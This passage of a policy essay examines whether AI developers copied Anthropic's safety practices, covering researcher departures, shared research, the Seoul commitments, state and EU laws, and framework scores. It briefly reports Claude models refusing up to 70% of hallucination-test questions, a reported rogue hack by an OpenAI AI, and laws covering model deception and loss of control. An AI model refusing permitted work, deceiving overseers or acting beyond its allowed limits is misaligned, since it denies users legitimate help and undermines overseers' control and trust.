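If Amodei's recruitment channel works, a company that loses candidates over a safety practice will take more interest in it. OpenAI's losses in 2024 are a partial test. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. That month Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that OpenAI's group working on the safety of highly capable AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16.

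Their motives varied. Schulman wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for it. Miles Brundage, co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, left OpenAI in October (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024), but he went to work outside the industry, so his departure gave no competitor an advantage. Anthropic has also lost staff, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team. He resigned in February 2026, writing of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*, 2026).

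OpenAI may have been responding to its losses when it took steps soon after them, though it was also under pressure from the press and Congress. In late May 2024 it set up a board Safety and Security Committee. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and it later hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post. So developers do compete for safety staff, as Amodei's argument requires. But recruits can see a committee and a well-paid senior post, while only insiders know whether researchers got more chips.

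Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates for jobs at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, because they have to fit the company's culture. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Still, competitors that adopt the practice because of this false impression could drop it once they discover how little candidates care.

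### Who uses published safety research

Adopting a competitor's published safety method is efficient because the adopter doesn't have to reinvent it. It is free riding only if the adopter does less safety work as a result.

Competitors have added to the sparse autoencoder, a method for interpreting language models. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the model's internal activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that translates this activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes it easier to tell what each one represents. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* demonstrated the method on a very small model in October 2023, a few weeks after independent researchers published similar work.

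In June 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and released its code. The following month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Producing it took about 15% as much computing power as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Both companies did their own research instead of relying on Anthropic's. But Sutskever and Leike co-wrote OpenAI's paper, so OpenAI's contribution came partly from the team it had just dissolved.

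Google DeepMind later cut back some of its interpretability research. In March 2025 its interpretability researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. By December they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The Future of Life Institute summarises their reasons as new opportunities from AI progress and lessons from the field's successes and failures. None of these reasons was that Anthropic's work had made theirs unnecessary.

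In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. This replaces much of the human work of labelling harmful answers. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models described a process "loosely inspired" by the method, with Google's content policies as the principles. This presumably saved Google some money, but no public information shows whether it spent the savings on other safety work, capabilities or something else.

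Competitors also use and improve each other's tests. In October 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short questions that measures how often a model gets facts wrong. Google reported its Gemini models' scores on it, and in September 2025 Google researchers published a 1,000-question version with incorrect answers and near-duplicates removed. However, SimpleQA measures accuracy rather than catastrophic risk.

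Safety techniques can also speed up the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. It became standard for chatbots largely because it made them more useful as well as better behaved. Such gains partly explain why companies keep doing their own safety research when they could read other companies' for free. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's safety and interpretability research has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit, which is why it does the work in-house. A competitor has the same commercial reasons to keep its own researchers, whom it also needs to apply other companies' papers.

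All these examples come from companies that published something. The four companies with no publications on the institute's list may be relying on others' research, but the list can't show whether they are.

### Paying and testing together

Competitors can also limit free riding by agreeing to contribute together. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. That October the forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, funded by the four companies and several philanthropists. This is a small sum for companies of their size, since $10 million is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's estimated expenses in 2025.

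The companies have since made separate grants too. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out between $5 million and $15 million a year, and grants from Anthropic that are usually worth about $1,000 in model access. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI or the other four companies it examined, so three years of visible grants by the leading developers had apparently not persuaded those companies to start one.

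The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised a much larger sum. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The money is part of a wider commitment that also covers health research, and the Foundation did not say how much would go to safety.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests and were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their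 safeguards.

Neither company could free ride on this exchange, because each had to test the other's models. Each also had its own models checked by people who had not designed them, which it could not have done alone. The companies remained rivals, and around the same time Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though it said it would keep allowing access for safety testing. Researchers from the two companies have also jointly mentored newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

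### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? OpenAI did on pledging computing power, and Anthropic did on reporting a share. On research the lead changed hands, and some methods came from outside both companies or from joint work.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? For research it does, since Google acknowledged using both Constitutional AI and SimpleQA. For budgets there is hardly anything to compare.

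3. What other causes were at work? Commercial value can explain much of the shared research, and press and political pressure can explain much of OpenAI's response to its departures.

4. What did the practice cost? The 20% pledge would have been costly to match, and nobody did so. Competitors did spend heavily on some published methods, but those methods also promised to help them understand or improve their own products.

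5. Did the company carry it out? On the available accounts, OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised to Superalignment. Anthropic's 6% is its own estimate for a single week.

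## The Seoul commitments and the laws that followed, 2024–2026

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing this, and the other thirteen agreed to do the same, though nobody had matched OpenAI's earlier pledge of computing power.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which contains eight commitments. Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which the risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and make them clear enough that somebody could tell whether a model had crossed one. It would also describe how it planned to keep risks below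 the thresholds. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The commitments let each company choose its own risk thresholds and judge for itself whether the remaining risk was below them. A company could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. The commitments covered only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments.

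According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), governments also undertook to work with companies on safeguards against models that might evade human oversight, and planned to agree on shared risk thresholds before the French summit. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds, and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity", but the companies' deadline remained in place.

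### Who published, and when

Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. The last column of this table uses METR's December 2025 comparison of the published frameworks to show which of three promised elements each framework lacked: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development.

| Signatory | First framework | Missing in December 2025 |
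|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Nothing |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Nothing |
| Google | May 2024, just before the summit | Nothing |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Thresholds, halt to development |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | Halt to deployment |
| Meta | February 2025 | Nothing |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Nothing |
| G42 | February 2025 | Nothing |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Halt to development |
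| Cohere | February 2025 | All three |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 | Halt to development |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025 | Thresholds, halt to deployment |
| IBM | None; summarised its existing AI governance | – |
| Samsung | None for severe risks; published one for AI on devices | – |
| Mistral | None as of June 2026 | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None as of June 2026 | – |
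| Inflection AI | None as of December 2025 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None as of December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None as of December 2025 | – |
| MiniMax (joined later) | None as of December 2025 | – |

So eight of the twenty had not published the frameworks they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count. METR had already found twelve frameworks in March 2025, so the total did not change in the next nine months. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had none. The latest check on the other six is the December 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so one of them may have published a framework since.

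Only six companies had frameworks containing all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42. That is fewer than a third of the signatories, and the count includes even weakly worded elements. Four of the six have since weakened their promises to pause.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Meta could read three competitors' frameworks for most of those 17 months.

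xAI only just met the deadline. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft that covered future models, and it said it would revise the draft within three months. It took six: the final version carries the date 20 August 2025. METR's March count of twelve included the draft, so a stricter count would have been eleven.

None of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published a framework. Since August 2023, however, Chinese providers of public chatbots and similar services have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, separately pledged to test models before release and throughout their use. But Zhang and colleagues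 cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, so lack of concern doesn't fully explain the company's silence. A likelier explanation is that a Chinese developer answers mainly to its own government, which has not required a framework of this kind. If so, Anthropic's example would have little effect on Z.ai.

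### What drove adoption

The later frameworks seem to be based on the early ones. In METR's excerpts, Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" are very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". G42 would act if a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, and Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for people with basic technical training. The Seoul text also follows the pattern that METR proposed and Anthropic first used.

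The early frameworks may also have made refusal awkward. A company that wanted to decline in May 2024 could hardly say that such a policy was impossible to write or commercially ruinous when three of its strongest competitors had one. This is plausible, but it is an inference about companies' motives. None of the later nine has said publicly that it published because Anthropic had.

The timing suggests that governments drove adoption instead. Three frameworks appeared in the eight months up to the Seoul summit, and two more in the rest of 2024. Seven followed between January and March 2025, most of them in the days around the Paris deadline. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Nearly all of that growth came in the first quarter. If recruits and customers had been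 persuading one company after another, adoption would probably have been more spread out, and it would not have stopped in March.

A deadline without penalties can't be the whole explanation either, because eight companies ignored it. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum that Zhang and colleagues list (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. The forum has issued guidance on what a framework should contain, so members may have learned from one another or felt peer pressure. Or perhaps the companies that joined were already willing to publish.

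On balance, the early publishers and METR seem to have shaped the content of the later frameworks, while the summit determined when they appeared. Meta is the best evidence for the summit's effect on timing. Despite Anthropic's example, Meta had not published a framework by the time of Seoul, but it published one a week before the deadline it had agreed to with two governments.

### Why pressure does not secure a minimum

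Adler objects that competitive pressure may not reach every developer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of twenty developers under such pressure has an independent 90% chance of adopting a safeguard. The expected number of adopters is eighteen, but the chance that all twenty adopt it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. In reality, companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. This could make universal adoption more likely, but it could also lead several companies to hold out together.

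Amodei's channels depend on recruits, customers and journalists who care about safety, and some companies have few such people to answer to or don't mind disappointing them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed warnings about extreme risks from AI as "distraction tactics". A researcher who turns Mistral down because it has no safety framework is unlikely to change Mensch's mind.

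The Future of Life Institute wrote in its summer 2025 index that without a common regulatory minimum, "a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards". When the companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the step but told Tech Monitor (2024) that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

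Several of the missing frameworks arguably don't matter much, because the commitments apply only to frontier models and some signatories were not building any. Most of Inflection's staff, for example, had left for Microsoft two months before it signed. That does not excuse Mistral or Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute ranks among the nine leading developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are also on the institute's list, never joined the twenty companies that volunteered to sign, and neither has a framework.

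### How frameworks became duties

Three sets of rules now require large developers to have a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first such American law, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December with nearly identical text. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that declines to sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

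| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, when the Act's duties began |
| Framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | The same, describing tests and safeguards "in detail" | Write it before putting a model on the market |
| Thresholds | Describe those the company uses | Describe how it tests for catastrophic risk | Measurable risk tiers, including one no current model of the company has reached |
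| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | None in the Code; under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. Each framework has to cover subjects listed in the law, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company decides where to set those thresholds. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can comply fully with lax thresholds but can be fined if it sets strict ones and then breaks its own rules.

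The American fines are also small for companies of this size. A public finding that a company broke its own safety policy might hurt it more than the fine.

The reporting duty is narrow too. In both states, a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, as does deception by a model if it materially raises such a risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI. The definition would explain that if nobody was hurt.

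The EU Code differs in that it could oblige a leader's competitors to follow its example, including those that don't care about their reputation. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), says that managing risk properly will often require signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. If one developer shows that a better safeguard is practical, regulators can ask other signatories why they are not using it. This could also make a leader more reluctant to reveal a costly safeguard, or make its competitors more eager to dispute that the safeguard works.

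The Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. Mistral has signed the Code, so it may have a framework that outsiders can't see. That would satisfy the Code but not the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

Illinois has also passed a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Britain helped to organise the Seoul commitments, and its new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most advanced AI, but it had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues reviewed its record in 2025.

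### Who supported the laws

The Future of Life Institute tracks developers' positions. The table includes SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after early objections | Endorsed | None listed | Endorsed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None listed | Endorsed | Signed |
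| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through trade groups | Trade group opposed | Declined |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its chief executive, supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Signed the safety chapter only |

A trade group does not necessarily speak for every member, so these entries are weaker evidence than a company's own statement. OpenAI took no formal stance on SB 53, but in 2025 it wrote to Newsom urging California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own, arguing that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

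OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill in 2026 can be explained more simply by its existing obligations than by Anthropic's influence. SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, so a similar law in Illinois would add little to its costs, and OpenAI itself argued that states should share a "common baseline". Its co-founder Greg Brockman has helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. OpenAI says that it does not fund such groups directly. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. On legislation, Anthropic has not clearly won over its competitors by example, and some people at those companies are funding the opposing side.

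### Whether voluntary frameworks made the laws possible

SB 53 depends on companies having a framework to disclose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and gives government the power to check what they say about it. Legislators would have found such a law harder to propose in early 2023, when no developer had published such a framework. By September 2025, twelve companies had one, and most of the largest developers could comply by extending their existing documents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the voluntary frameworks "have informed binding regulation" in the EU, California and New York.

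Some of the people who designed the frameworks intended them to shape later laws. Karnofsky has argued that voluntary "if-then commitments" of this kind could serve as prototypes for regulation. Anthropic hoped its policy would inform laws, and this has partly happened.

Legislators acted before safety frameworks were widely adopted. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in early December 2023, when Anthropic's framework was the only one published. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when there were two. The frameworks can't have been necessary for governments to want regulation, though they may have shaped its form.

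Voluntary frameworks may even have made the laws weaker, because they offered legislators a compromise in which companies would disclose and follow their own rules instead of meeting a standard set by someone else. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he had expanded SB 53 based on the group's recommendations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying then weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. But a stronger law might not have passed even if no company had published a framework, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that voluntary adoption made a disclosure law easier to pass.

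### Following a leader after 2025

Since 1 January 2026, the law has required large developers in California to have a framework, so having one is little evidence of Anthropic's influence. The same is true of anything else the law requires, such as reporting incidents. What a company does beyond its legal duties can still be evidence of influence.

Anthropic covers its duties under California and EU law in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it easier to tell what the company does by choice from what the law requires. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. Competitors that copy the compliance framework are probably just obeying the law, so copying something found only in the voluntary policy would be better evidence of a race to the top.

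Meta's second framework, from 2026, goes partly beyond what SB 53 requires. In it, Meta says it will assess catastrophic risks from using its models internally and send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. SB 53 requires something very similar, which is enough to explain that commitment. But Meta also promises to publish a "model spec", a document describing how it intends its models to behave. SB 53 does not require one, and the EU Code, which Meta declined to sign, calls for one only in a company's report on its model. Anthropic published a document of this kind in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024. Meta is plausibly following them, although it had not published its own when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

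Developers may have even less room to lead voluntarily. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the state sets the standards, it will need examples of what is achievable and will probably take them from the most careful developers. A leader could then influence its competitors mainly through regulators.

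### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published before the Seoul summit. The other nine came after it, so they could have copied any of the three, or METR.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? The content does, through shared levels, thresholds and vocabulary. The companies' public reason for publishing was the promise they had made at Seoul.

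3. What other causes were at work? The Paris deadline is a stronger explanation for the burst of adoption in early 2025 than any competitor's example. From 2026 the law is a sufficient explanation for most large American developers.

4. What did the practice cost? Writing a framework is cheap for a company that trains frontier models, so the twelve that did so may have felt only slight pressure. The eight that did not are more informative, because a public promise and the example of their competitors failed to obtain even this much from them.

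5. Did the company carry it out? Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, and the institute lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, which no signatory had to fear when it made its promises in Seoul.

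## How strong the adopted frameworks are

A framework can mention a subject without committing the company to much. METR lists nine of the twelve published policies as covering how often the company will test its models. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored four of those nine at 10% or less on the same subject. METR's list shows how widely companies adopted the parts of a framework, but SaferAI's scores are a better guide to whether they also adopted the leader's stricter commitments.

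### Scores for the twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did the scoring for SaferAI, using the versions available in October 2025. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four dimensions with equal weight:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
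- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what would tell it that it was near the limit.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued testing.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 75% if it covers it in detail with minor gaps. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

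| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
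| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest score that any company got on each criterion. It represents a hypothetical framework made entirely of provisions that companies have already written.

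The standard is deliberately demanding. It is based on practices that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop, so a score of 34% doesn't mean Anthropic's policy is a third as good as it could reasonably be. The comparisons between companies are more useful than the absolute scores.

### How one criterion works

One criterion is whether a framework sets out, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area. Meta's framework scored 75%. It lists outcomes the company must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind's framework scored 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define those terms. It also sets no limit for the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals, on the grounds that its thresholds for that risk are still exploratory.

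The criterion is one of three that together make up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. That score is worth 35% of its dimension, and the dimension is worth 25% of the total:

```
weight of the criterion = 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 2.3%
effect on the total     = 2.3% × (75 − 10)          = 1.5 points
```

Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind is only about one point, so this criterion alone could account for it. The order also depends on what a rater counts. AI Lab Watch, which looks at research and other conduct as well as frameworks, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Small differences in the table mean very little, but the gap between the top two companies and the median is much harder to attribute to the choice of weights.

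### What competitors did not copy

A company at the median could raise its score from 18% to 34% by matching Anthropic on every criterion. It could reach 54% by taking the strongest provision from each of its competitors' frameworks, which are all public. Two years after Anthropic's first policy, no company had done either.

Seven companies published their first frameworks in early 2025, when they had at least five earlier ones to copy from. Their frameworks average 17%, half of Anthropic's score. G42 scored highest of the seven, at 24%, but SaferAI helped write its framework, which is a reason to be careful with that score. The seven companies adopted the thresholds and vocabulary of the early frameworks but apparently left out many of the provisions that would bind them.

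Cost doesn't always explain the omissions. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance. Creating such a post costs little compared with training a frontier model, yet no other company scored above 25% for having an equivalent, and the median was 0%. The others may not have wanted to make one executive responsible for slowing development, or they may have such a person but not mention it in the framework.

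The record on testing schedules is worse, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have copied Anthropic and then stopped. Their first frameworks tied new tests to increases in effective compute, as Anthropic's did. By October 2025, OpenAI scored 0% for test frequency and Google DeepMind 10%, while Anthropic scored 100%. Naver, which published its framework soon after Google DeepMind, still promised tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and scored 90%.

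Anthropic has not copied everything useful from its competitors either. It scored 10% on having a committee that advises management on risk, while OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

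Companies could not have copied some of the missing provisions from a competitor. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored above 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk. In risk analysis, even the combined framework reaches only 39%. In governance it reaches 75%, against a median of 20%, so good provisions exist there but most companies have not adopted them. A race to the top should be fastest where a competitor has already drafted the provisions, yet the gap between the combined framework and the median is widest in governance.

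### Commitments that weakened in revision

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which made it possible to compare versions.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, from August, says only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became something that xAI "may" do.

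The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, removed a number from one of its thresholds. The second version described AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The third version also replaced three named internal councils that had a part in safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". The company previously said it "will" update its arguments for a model's safety through further testing, but now says it "may" update them "if deemed necessary".

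Neither company publicly explained these changes well enough for an outsider to tell whether they were simply a retreat from its commitments. A company could have good reasons for such changes. It might have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it might have shortened the document but kept the practice.

The 34% figure applies to a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026 and explained the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. It removed the promise to pause unilaterally, so competitors that wanted to match Anthropic's framework after that date were matching one without that promise.

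### Whether the laggards are catching up

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do and disclose as well as on their written frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded companies in the domains they knew best. The overall grade is the average across six domains.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
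|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose. Anthropic's did not change, and those of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, so most of the laggards moved further from the leader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) had already described a "clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible in that December edition. Despite the bad publicity, xAI and DeepSeek did worse seven months later.

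Some of the decline may come from changes in the index. The July edition added indicators for serious safety incidents and for military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each indicator. xAI skipped the institute's survey for the first time, and the reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors. A lower grade for those reasons is weak evidence of how strong its framework is.

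Meta is the best candidate for a lagging developer that is catching up. The institute credits it with adding detail to its framework on identifying risks and on how they could lead to harm. However, Meta revised its framework after California law required it to have one, so the improvement can't be attributed to Anthropic's example alone.

One clear case of a company matching a competitor runs in the other direction, with Anthropic matching OpenAI. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's". By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had published one. Both the advice and OpenAI's example came before the change, which was easy to make. The other seven companies had the same example but had not published such a policy, though Google DeepMind and Meta had made some details available.

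### Whether companies keep their promises

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the sixteen signatories had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tested its models with outside attackers and whether it limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence, but leaks and press reports did not count.

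The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four). Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had much less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores but, as with the frameworks, membership may not be the reason, since they are also among the companies with the most staff to write such documents.

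Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies disclosed, so the low scores could mean that companies neglect whatever outsiders can't check, or that they protect their weights well and keep the details from thieves. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues did not test whether companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

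A missing model card is easier to interpret, because anyone can see whether one exists. Developers normally publish a card with each new model, describing its abilities, limitations and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card and published one about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but the public was already using the model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share the results of its tests. At that time the framework was still the February draft. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework came out the month after Grok 4, without those thresholds. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 that August too.

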